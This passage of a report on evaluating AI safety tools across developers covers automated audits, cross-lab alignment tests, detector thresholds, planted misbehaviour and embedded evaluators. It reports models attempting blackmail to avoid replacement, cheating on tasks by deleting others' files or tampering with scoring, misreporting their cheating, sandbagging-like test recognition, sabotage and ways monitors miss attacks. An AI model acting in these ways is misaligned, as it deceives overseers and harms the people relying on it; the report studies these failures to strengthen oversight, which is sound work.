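Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played the user and judged the transcripts in all of those tests. On 40 transcripts that the researchers had scored by hand, its scores agreed well with theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.86, the highest of 11 judge models. Gupta and colleagues note that this is partly because they had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models.

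They also checked whether Bloom could find behaviour they knew was there. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 a hidden instruction to behave oddly, for example by becoming more and more cheerful, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of ten oddities. The tenth was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already engaged in about as often as the instructed one. This is good evidence that Bloom works on Claude models, but it doesn't establish that a negative result on a Gemini or Qwen model would be as reliable.

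The choice of auditor can change the result a lot. In the cheerfulness test, the two versions of Claude differed by about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six with other auditors. A laboratory that used GPT-5 for this test might have concluded that the model had no such habit. But the researchers found GPT-5 better at simulating complicated coding environments, so no auditor was best at everything.

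Rankings of the tested models can also change with the audit's settings. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves, changed one setting at a time and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied how much the auditor reasoned. They report that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased at every level of reasoning. This is inconsistent with a W of 0.38, because W can't fall below 0.6 if one of the four models always ranks last.

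### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal alignment tests on each other's public models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, such as filters, because these would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore concern the models and not the products customers use.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. The table shows the main results.

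| Subject | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Replayed conversations in which people had pushed OpenAI models to break a standing instruction | Both Claude models did slightly better than o3 and much better than the rest |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above Claude; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker |
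| Factual accuracy | Questions about people and obscure facts, without web browsing | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; OpenAI's models answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 agent tasks, 100 runs each | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did worst |

Claude's lead on conflicting instructions is weaker evidence than it would be on a neutral test, because human testers had found the test conversations by attacking OpenAI's models. The test therefore concentrated on those models' weaknesses and could miss Claude's. The scheming tasks had a similar bias, since OpenAI and Apollo Research had developed almost all of them against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Even so, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models schemed at nearly the same rate overall.

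The small advantage of OpenAI's reasoning models over Claude on jailbreaks came mostly from mistakes by the automatic grader. In one example, a landlord who despises babies and disabled people asked for a respectable way to turn them away. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed only lawful criteria, such as credit history, and told the landlord to apply them to everyone. OpenAI staff read a large sample of the responses marked as failures and found grading mistakes on every model, but more on Claude, which tended to redirect requests that other models bluntly refused.

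Anthropic's tests used Claude-based auditors in thousands of simulated conversations, along with hand-built scenarios. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with simulated misuse, including bioweapons development, much more readily than o3 or the Claude models. All the models sometimes attempted blackmail to avoid being replaced when the scenario gave them a strong reason and an easy opportunity.

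Neither company treated the exercise as a precise ranking. OpenAI pointed to differences in access and to each company's greater familiarity with its own models. Anthropic acknowledged that its scenarios were artificial and that using Claude for scoring might have introduced bias. OpenAI also saw an advantage in Anthropic's tests, which covered subjects such as whistleblowing and spirituality that OpenAI's own tests didn't emphasise.

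The results give little support to the idea that a company's tests favor its own models. A rival's model ranked ahead of Anthropic's largest model on Anthropic's tests, and Claude ranked ahead of o3 on OpenAI's instruction tests. As with stored attacks, though, a company's tests can come to favor its own models once it trains later ones on the failures those tests have found.

### Tests by outside evaluators

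The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has no model of its own to favour, compared three open-weight Chinese models with American ones in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

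Differences in grading or set-up are unlikely to explain the gap between DeepSeek's 94% and the American models' 8%. Training might explain part of it, because American developers have had strong reason to train their models against common jailbreaks. DeepSeek's failures are real either way, but the American models' 8% is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new attack.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a more recent comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Cheating also includes tampering with the software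 that scores the work.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so knowing who developed a model doesn't reliably predict how it will behave.

The published rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a single scenario in which a model always cheats adds four percentage points. Two such scenarios could produce the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash would require at least 16, so a few unusual tasks can't explain it. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to stop them from entering training data, but this prevents outsiders from examining every scenario and deciding whether they would call the behaviour cheating.

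A cheating rate depends on the tasks used to measure it, so a company's models may cheat rarely on Gray Swan's tasks but more often on others. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. The Decoder reports that all five tried to get round the rules, in 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview and up to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These figures don't conflict with Gray Swan's, because the five models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and models may break rules more often on hacking tasks.

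Evaluators can't rely on questioning a model afterwards to find out whether it tried to cheat. UK AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, the models may have misunderstood the rules.

Cheating also distorts tests of ability. CAISI, a centre within the US standards agency NIST, argues in an article published by NIST that a loophole penalises models that do the task as intended. A model that looks up the answers can appear more capable than one that does not. When Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmark answers, the performance of models with search tools fell by about 15%.

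### Training on cases like the test

A developer's own models may do well on its tests because it has trained them on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models and a test of fictional dilemmas. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better and cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

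If Anthropic had compared its directly trained model with another developer's on the fictional dilemmas alone, its own model would have had an unfair advantage because its training had prepared it for them. A test built on GPT-Red's attacks could favor GPT-5.6 in the same way.

Training aimed at a benchmark can also produce real improvements. In another study from Anthropic, AI agents looked for ways to correct ten alignment failures and measured their progress on a set of benchmarks. The best methods also reduced the failures on a held-out benchmark and in Petri audits, including in models up to 4.7 times larger. Developers therefore need a different test to tell whether a good score on a benchmark they trained for reflects a real improvement.

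Petri is no longer a fully independent check on Claude. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so its staff have had many chances to notice and correct the failures Petri detects, even if Anthropic doesn't train on its transcripts. Petri is public, so rivals can use it the same way, which would reduce Anthropic's advantage but make a good Petri score less informative for every developer. Bloom generates new scenarios for each run, so memorised answers don't help, but a model can still become familiar with the general style.

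### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the audit will underestimate how often it misbehaves. Let *r* be the rate of misbehaviour when the model takes the scenario for real, and let *a* be the share of scenarios it recognises as tests. If it behaves perfectly in those, then

measured rate = (1 − *a*) × *r*

Suppose models never misbehave in scenarios they recognise as tests, and let *r* be the rate at which they misbehave in the others. A model with *r* = 20% that recognises 10% of the scenarios has a measured rate of 18%, while a model with *r* = 40% that recognises 60% has a measured rate of 16%. The audit would rank the second model as slightly safer, although it misbehaves twice as often when it doesn't recognise the test.

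Models differ in how often they recognise that they are being tested. In Bloom's main tests, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly produced comments that they were probably being tested. Anthropic says this makes it harder to compare Sonnet 4.5 with other models in Petri, where Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5 only slightly. In their favouritism test, Gupta and colleagues tried to correct for the problem by removing transcripts in which Sonnet 4.5 seemed aware of the test, along with unrealistic or invalid ones. The elicitation rate then rose slightly.

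This correction relies on the model stating its suspicion. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might show its awareness less. Forkast favours the second explanation because GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned more often about how it would be graded, but reasoning about grading isn't the same as knowing that a scenario is a test of alignment.

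More realistic scenarios should help. Dish, an addition to Petri, can run an audit with the system prompt and surrounding software that a model has in real use. A developer has both for its own products but often lacks them for a rival's, so it could end up testing its own model in a more realistic setting.

### Different tools and different effort

Giving every model the same prompts can still put some at a disadvantage. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to tutor a student in mathematics without giving away the answer. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", instructions that rank above the user's, and Claude has no equivalent. OpenAI left it out to keep the comparison direct. With the message included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1, which had done poorly without it, scored above 0.75. Including the message is closer to what a careful customer would get, but it makes the comparison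 less fair because the models no longer run under identical conditions.

Anthropic's tests may in turn have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage, because most of them described tools in ordinary text, contrary to OpenAI's recommendations for its interface. Some tests also depended on prefilling, which OpenAI doesn't offer to outside users. An auditor that can prefill one model's replies but not another's has an extra way to make the first one misbehave.

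The amount of reasoning that evaluators allow can improve or worsen a model's results. In Bloom's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less when allowed more reasoning, mostly because it identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge. In OpenAI's scheming tests, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without. An evaluator who uses one setting for all models could therefore improve some models' results and worsen others'.

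A model can also look safe because it is incapable, and it could behave less safely if given better tools or more attempts. OpenAI's staff noticed that Claude resisted some jailbreaks written in rarely used languages, apparently because it didn't understand the languages. In Anthropic's sabotage tests, the Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, but mainly because they were generally better agents. After allowing for this, the researchers found o4-mini relatively effective at sabotage.

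### Are shared tests the most portable tool?

Shared tests are easier to move between developers than any tool that reads activations. Petri and Bloom have each run on more than a dozen models without retraining. Outside bodies can use them too, and UK AISI has made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. A transcript that shows a model misbehaving is also itself evidence of the problem, whoever built the test, just as a successful attack is. OpenAI and Apollo used one set of scenarios to check whether models withhold or distort information relevant to their task, and found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did.

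The case against relying on shared tests is that most users want to compare models or confirm that one is safe, and these conclusions are much less portable. The ranking of three Claude models changed with the auditor's reasoning effort, even though the models came from one company and had the same tools. Evaluators comparing models from different companies also have to deal with unequal preparation, different rates of test recognition, and graders that misread an unfamiliar style. A grader may also favour writing from its own model family or have other faults. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists mislabelling among the failures observed in frontier models.

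The evidence supports using shared tests to find misbehaviour in external models, and to compare models whose results differ by a very large margin, as with DeepSeek's jailbreak results or the top and bottom of Gray Swan's table. It doesn't support choosing between two models whose scores differ by a few points. A low score from one auditor also isn't enough to conclude that an external model is free of misbehaviour, particularly if nobody has shown that the auditor can find planted misbehaviour in a model from that developer.

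Small differences would be more meaningful if evaluators repeated each audit with auditors and judges from different companies, and reported results both with identical tools and with the tools that suit each model best. Government safety institutes have tried a version of this. Singapore AISI describes an exercise in which members of an international network tested the same model using two testing platforms and compared how their methods affected the results.

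Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that no AI company controls it. This should make the scenarios and scoring rules more credible to Anthropic's rivals. Whoever runs Petri still has to pick one model as the auditor and another as the judge, and the most capable candidates come from the companies whose models Petri tests.

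## Checking error rates before a tool is used on an unfamiliar model

Before a laboratory relies on a tool to judge a rival's model, it needs to know how many false alarms the tool will raise on that model and how much misbehaviour it will miss. A high AUROC is not enough to determine either, because both also depend on the threshold.

### When all the scores move

Suppose a detector's scores on the home model follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless cases average 0 and harmful ones average 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless cases and catches 75% of the harmful ones. On the rival's model, every score might be one point higher or one point lower, perhaps because of that model's writing style. The table shows the results for a million cases, 1,000 of them harmful, if the threshold stays the same.

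| Scores on the new model | False positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Harmful cases caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at home | 1.0% | 75% | 9,990 | 750 | 7% |
| One point higher | 9.2% | 95% | about 92,000 | 953 | 1% |
| One point lower | 0.04% | 37% | about 440 | 372 | 46% |

The AUROC is 0.983 in every row because the ranking doesn't change. If π is the share of all cases that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of alerts that are real is

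precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Staff would soon notice 92,000 false alarms. The downward shift is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. Nearly half of the alerts are now real, so anyone who judged the detector by its alerts would think it had improved, although it misses 628 of the 1,000 harmful cases.

Precision also depends on how often the model misbehaves. With the original scores, precision would rise from 7% to 43% if one case in 100 were harmful instead of one in 1,000. A laboratory therefore can't apply a precision figure from its own model to an unfamiliar model, even if the detector's error rates stay the same.

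### Threshold failures in real detectors

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested five jailbreak detectors on four open-weight models in *Beyond AUROC* (2026). They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection of instructions. One detector, MTK, then flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model. Only the prompts had changed, so a laboratory that also changes the model could see larger errors.

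The same rule can also fail much more often on one model than on another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail based on text similarity. Its calibrated threshold produced no false alarms in 192 cases for either of two models, Luna and Sol, but on new tasks it flagged 8% of Luna's harmless replies and 36% of Sol's. Testing only Luna would not have revealed the problem with Sol.

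When Tsatsos moved probes from base models to their successors, the probes kept almost the same AUROC but raised more false alarms. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models derived from them.

Detection at a strict threshold can also fall sharply when AUROC drops only slightly. Across the model updates that Duan tested, the median AUROC of harmfulness probes fell by 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. Resetting the threshold can't recover this loss, because the comparison already holds the false positive rate at 1%.

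### What results at home can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on new data. Let S be the data from the home model, T the data from the rival's model and *h* the classifier. Leaving out a correction for sample size, the bound is

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d*(S, T) + λ

The left side is the classifier's error rate on the rival's model, and ε_S(*h*) is its error rate on the laboratory's own model. The laboratory can measure the second rate with its existing labels.

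The divergence term, ½*d*(S, T), measures how much the two sets of data differ, and is defined as the largest difference between them in how often any two classifiers of the chosen type disagree. The laboratory can estimate it without labels by training a classifier to tell the two models' outputs apart. If a classifier of the right type succeeds 90% of the time on each model, the term is at least 0.8, and the bound allows an error rate above 80%. Models from different companies often have recognisable styles, so the bound will often be too loose to use.

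But a large divergence doesn't mean the tool will fail. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), standard statistical tests detected a shift in every task but couldn't distinguish the tasks where calibration failed badly from those where it held.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the chosen type could achieve on the two models. It is large when the same evidence should be labeled differently for each model. Suppose both models produce the same texts, and in 10% of them an agent reports that it couldn't find a file. The home model writes this only when the file is missing, but the rival's model writes it to avoid work. A monitor that reads only the text must give both models the same verdict, so it will be wrong about these texts for one of them. This makes λ 10%, and a monitor that made no errors on the home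 model is wrong about 10% of the rival's texts.

The divergence in this example is zero because the texts are identical. Checking whether the files existed would reveal the problem, but collecting more unlabelled text from the rival's model never would. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring this term usually requires at least some labelled data from the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a related impossibility result, which is that the source data provide no information about how to label a kind of case that occurs only in the target. A new form of misbehaviour would be such a case.

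Even with a tight bound on overall error, the laboratory would know little about how well the tool detects rare misbehaviour. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything has an error rate of only 0.1%. The laboratory has to measure misses and false alarms separately, and it needs harmful examples to measure misses.

### Holding out whole model families

A laboratory can test how well a tool transfers by using models for which it already has labels. It develops the tool on some model families, fixes every setting, including the threshold, and then tests the tool on a family not used in development, as *CHORD* did for hallucination detectors. Holding out one model isn't enough if closely related models remain in the development set.

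Bakker and Louizos finalized their transferred probes before testing them on models from new families. The table compares the AUROCs on these models with the average for models held out one at a time from the development pool. For the trivia and unsafe-reply tasks, that pool contained several Llama and Qwen models, so most held-out models still had another model from the same family in it.

| What the probe predicts | Held out from the pool | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
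|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer to a trivia question | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails prompts | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Whether a mathematical solution will be correct | 0.78 | – | – | 0.52 |

The trivia probes worked just as well on new model families, but most of the safety results were worse. The mathematics probe performed close to chance on GPT-OSS, although a probe trained directly on GPT-OSS reached about 0.79, so the model contained the information. Success on one task is therefore weak evidence that a tool for another task will transfer to the same model.

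The BeaverTails figures are also very uncertain, because only 1.0% to 4.8% of the new models' replies were unsafe, which would be between two and ten replies in a test set of 200 prompts. Testers usually have this problem when they wait for a model to misbehave by itself.

The number of model families tested also limits what a rehearsal can show. If a laboratory holds out three families, a tool that fails on 63% of all families would still pass on all three 5% of the time, even if the three were a random sample. Testing thousands of cases from each family wouldn't change that, so rehearsals can't replace a check on the rival's model itself.

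### Resetting the threshold

The laboratory next runs the rival's model on tasks like those it will be used for, collects harmless outputs and sets the threshold so that the tool flags the desired share of them. If all scores have risen by one point, as in the opening example, the threshold moves from 2.33 to 3.33, which restores both the 1% false positive rate and the 75% detection rate.

If only the harmless scores have risen, the same correction restores the false positive rate but leaves detection at 37%. Harmless data can't show which of these has happened. In tests of two vision-language models, *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) found false positive rates of up to 79% with the old thresholds. Resetting the thresholds brought the average false positive rate to about 5%, the intended level, but the detectors then caught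 only 13% of harmful cases on one model and 7% on the other. No threshold could have done much better at that false positive rate.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an even clearer failure in prompt injection detectors. With thresholds set at a 1% false positive rate on direct attacks, the detectors missed 69% to 97% of one set of indirect attacks, which reach the model through documents. One detector scored harmless documents so high that limiting false positives to 1% required the maximum threshold, at which it missed more than 98% of indirect attacks.

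Averages can hide failures on particular attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's threshold using real users' prompts, its average detection rate for attacks on Llama-3 fell from 93% to 74%. But it caught only 0.2% of SAA suffix attacks, despite an AUROC of 0.918 on them. A tool can have a high AUROC and still miss nearly every attack. For example, if every attack scored higher than exactly 92% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of harmless prompts would catch none of the attacks.

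MTK compares each prompt with a bank of reference prompts, so the researchers added SAA-like examples to the bank. On Llama-3, this raised detection of SAA to 100% but reduced average detection of the other attacks from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 44% to 32% and average detection of the other attacks from 47% to 10%. A laboratory that fixes a detector on its own model therefore has to test the fix again on another developer's model.

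The harmless sample also has to be large. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of harmless cases needed to estimate a false positive rate *p* to within a relative error *r*, with about 95% confidence:

*n* ≈ 4 / (*r*²*p*)

Estimating a 1% error rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 cases, and estimating a 0.1% rate with the same relative precision takes 64,000. With 200 cases, a measured rate of 5% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Berlin's method also converts each new detector's raw scores to a fixed scale, on which a score of 0.5 always corresponds to a false positive rate of 0.1%. Staff can then keep the same alert rules when the detector changes. However, Berlin tested the method on credit card fraud, not language models.

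Many language-model monitors also give whole-number scores, which limits how precisely their thresholds can be set. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a monitor based on Kimi K3 flagged only 23 of 3,846 harmless runs (0.6%) at a threshold meant to flag at most 1%. Many runs had the same score, so lowering the threshold to the next whole number could have pushed the rate above 1%. Two monitors set to the same nominal rate may therefore have different actual false-positive rates.

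The laboratory must also check that its "harmless" sample is harmless. Suppose the rival's model misbehaves in 2% of the sampled runs and the detector ranks all of these above the rest. A threshold that flags the top 1% would miss half of the misbehaving runs. Someone should read the highest-scoring runs before setting the threshold.

### Planting known misbehaviour

To estimate how often the tool misses misbehavior, the laboratory needs cases in which the rival's model is known to have misbehaved. It can instruct the model to misbehave or, if the weights are open, fine-tune a copy to do so. It then mixes these cases with ordinary ones and runs the tool without changing the threshold.

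If the tool catches all 100 planted cases, its true miss rate may still be above zero. A tool with miss rate *m* catches all 100 with probability (1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

If a tool misses none of 100 test cases, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence only that the tool misses no more than about 3% of such cases. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss. If the tool misses five of 100, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 10%.

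These calculations assume independent cases. If the 100 cases are 20 variations on each of five scenarios, and the tool catches either all or none of the variations on a scenario, the test effectively has five cases, and catching all five is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. The laboratory should therefore report the numbers of separate scenarios and transcripts, and give results for each kind of misbehaviour.

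Planted cases can also differ from ordinary ones in ways that have nothing to do with misbehaviour. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, describe a contest to find artificial alien signals inserted into real telescope recordings. The organisers matched the averages and the spread, but the inserted signals used a less precise number format, and that tiny difference was enough to identify them. Fine-tuning a model to misbehave could similarly change its style or activations in ways that a detector picks up. A useful control is a second copy of the model, fine-tuned in the same way on harmless behaviour. If the tool flags that copy too, it is probably detecting the fine-tuning.

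A harder problem is whether planted misbehaviour resembles the natural kind. Planted misbehaviour is useful because the laboratory knows the correct labels and can produce as many examples as it needs. A tool that misses crude planted lies has a serious weakness, whatever natural lies look like. But Smith and his co-authors argue that a model trained to deceive may have learned only a reflex, so its lies could look quite different inside the model from natural ones.

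There is evidence that one kind of planted case can't substitute for another. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) found that probes could detect a model trained to hide its intentions but not one trained to believe that its harmful behaviour was right. The gap that Cooney and his co-authors found between instructed lies and trained concealment also supports this. Planted cases from the home model can't substitute for cases planted in the unfamiliar model either. Tsatsos cites work on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. In that work, directions that detected sleeper agents worked across different hidden goals on the same base model, but not across base models.

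Planted cases are therefore better for showing that a tool is bad than for showing that it is good. Suppose a tool catches all 100 planted cases, but only half of the model's natural misbehaviour resembles them. The test puts an upper limit of 3% on the miss rate for that half and no limit on the rate for the other half, so the overall miss rate could be as high as 51.5%. Planting several kinds of misbehaviour can increase the share of natural misbehaviour that the test covers, but the laboratory cannot directly measure that share.

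### What conformal methods need

Conformal methods choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses such a threshold to stop conversations in which a user gradually leads a model into a jailbreak. Suppose a laboratory has 99 labelled attack conversations and wants to stop at least 95% of attacks before the model gives an unsafe reply. It picks the least strict threshold that stops at least 95 of the 99 in time. The next attack then has at least a 95% chance of being stopped in time. This holds however good or bad the detector is, but with a bad detector the threshold also stops many innocent conversations.

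The guarantee requires the calibration attacks and the next attack to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Zhang and colleagues point out that this requirement is less strict than it sounds, because an attacker can still adapt within a conversation. It would hold if the developer hired testers at random from the same pool as future attackers. It wouldn't generally hold if the calibration attacks targeted the model the tool was built on and the next one targets another developer's model, or if the calibration cases were planted and the next one occurs naturally.

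The number of calibration examples also limits how low an error rate can be guaranteed. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows that with *n* examples, no useful guarantee is possible for an error rate below 1/(*n* + 1). Guaranteeing that a tool misses at most 1% of attacks therefore requires at least 99 labelled attacks.

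Some methods correct for a known shift in the data. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration case by how much more common such a case is in the new data than in the old. In the paper's test on aerofoil noise, prediction ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 82% of the time after a shift, and weighting raised the rate to 91%. The method works only if the weights are accurate and the correct label for a given input stays the same. A laboratory can estimate the weights from the rival's unlabelled outputs, but in the missing-file example the correct label changes.

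Weighting also reduces the effective number of cases to about

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

If 100 of 1,000 home texts resemble the rival's and get a weight of 10, while the other 900 get 0.1, the sample is only as informative as about 119 equally weighted texts.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) describes a method in which a classifier trained on the old data labels the new data, and those labels are then used for calibration. The guarantee depends on how accurate the classifier was on the old data and on a limit to how far the examples with each label have shifted between the old data and the new. A laboratory testing for misbehaviour couldn't verify that limit without labelled examples of misbehaviour from the rival's model.

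Without a correction, conformal thresholds often fail on new data. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, moved thresholds between datasets for tasks such as question answering and data extraction, and the error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 cases. Thresholds can also become too strict. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), no answers from Qwen or Gemma on one multiple-choice test passed a threshold taken from another.

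Any update to the rival's model can break exchangeability again, and the usual remedy is to recalibrate on fresh data. An open-weight model stays fixed once the laboratory has downloaded it, but a company can change a closed model without notice. The laboratory can check for such changes by regularly rerunning a fixed set of harmless prompts and planted harmful cases. It needs both because an update could change the scores of harmful cases without changing those of harmless ones.

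## What outside evaluators can run with the access they have

A tester needs an unfamiliar model's outputs to reset a threshold and its activations to refit a probe. A rival developer may refuse to share the activations. Independent evaluators usually have no model of their own, so they depend on each developer for access.

### Matching tools to access

The table shows the least access each kind of tool needs and whether an outsider can usually get it.

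| Tool | Least access needed | Open-weight model | Closed model, public interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard classifiers, stored attacks | Inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Attack generators | Inputs and outputs (word probabilities help) | Yes | Yes, often without the probabilities |
| Automated audits | Inputs and outputs (prefilling helps) | Yes | Yes, sometimes without prefilling |
| Monitors for written reasoning | Full reasoning text | Yes | Often only a summary |
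| Probes, refitted or translated | Activations | Yes | No |
| Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders | Activations from millions of tokens | Yes | No |
| Misbehaviour planted by fine-tuning | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | Yes | Only if the developer sells fine-tuning |
| Studies of how misbehaviour arose in training | Training checkpoints | Only if the developer released them | No |

Steering needs more than a service that merely reports activations, because the evaluator has to change them while the model is running.

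Outside evaluators can run nearly every test on an open-weight model, but anyone can modify the model after release. The results apply to the exact file tested, so a company that builds a product on a fine-tuned copy has to repeat the checks. Only the developer can modify a closed model, but outsiders are usually limited to tools that work on text.

Even a small addition to text access, such as the probabilities of a model's possible answers, can greatly reduce the number of queries evaluators need. Suppose a model answers "yes" 2% of the time when asked whether it would disable its own monitor. By Berlin's rule, estimating that rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 3,200 sampled answers, whereas the probabilities of "yes" and "no" give it in one query. However, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note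 that outsiders can also use these probabilities to infer hidden details of a model, such as the length of its activations. They suggest that legal agreements with evaluators could address this risk.

### From short tests to embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators have usually tested closed models through the developer's interface, shortly before release. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could see its reasoning on two of those days. Apollo used six test environments to look for deception and sabotage. Three days may be enough to run prepared audits, but it leaves little time to collect labelled examples of misbehaviour from the new model and measure how much a detector misses. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS, argues that Apollo, CAISI and the evaluation group METR all lack the time and access they need for rigorous testing.

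Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need more than extra time with the finished model. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. For instance, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

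In May, Apollo Research (2026) called for white-box access, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The case for access to activations is strongest when a model has stopped writing down its suspicion that it is being tested but may still represent it internally. An evaluator would still have to show that a probe for test recognition works on that model.

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September 2026. That month, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the research organisation GovAI, recommended that developers start such assessments at once. GovAI wants them to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

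OpenAI then published its principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that much of the work centres on safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. They would also test safeguards against jailbreaks with "grey box" access, which falls between black-box and white-box access. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

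The first four assessors signed up in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table summarises their terms. Transluce's details come from its post *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) collected the details for the other three in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Own tools |
|---|---|---|---|
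| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, training data, monitoring systems | Independent tests, with compute from OpenAI |
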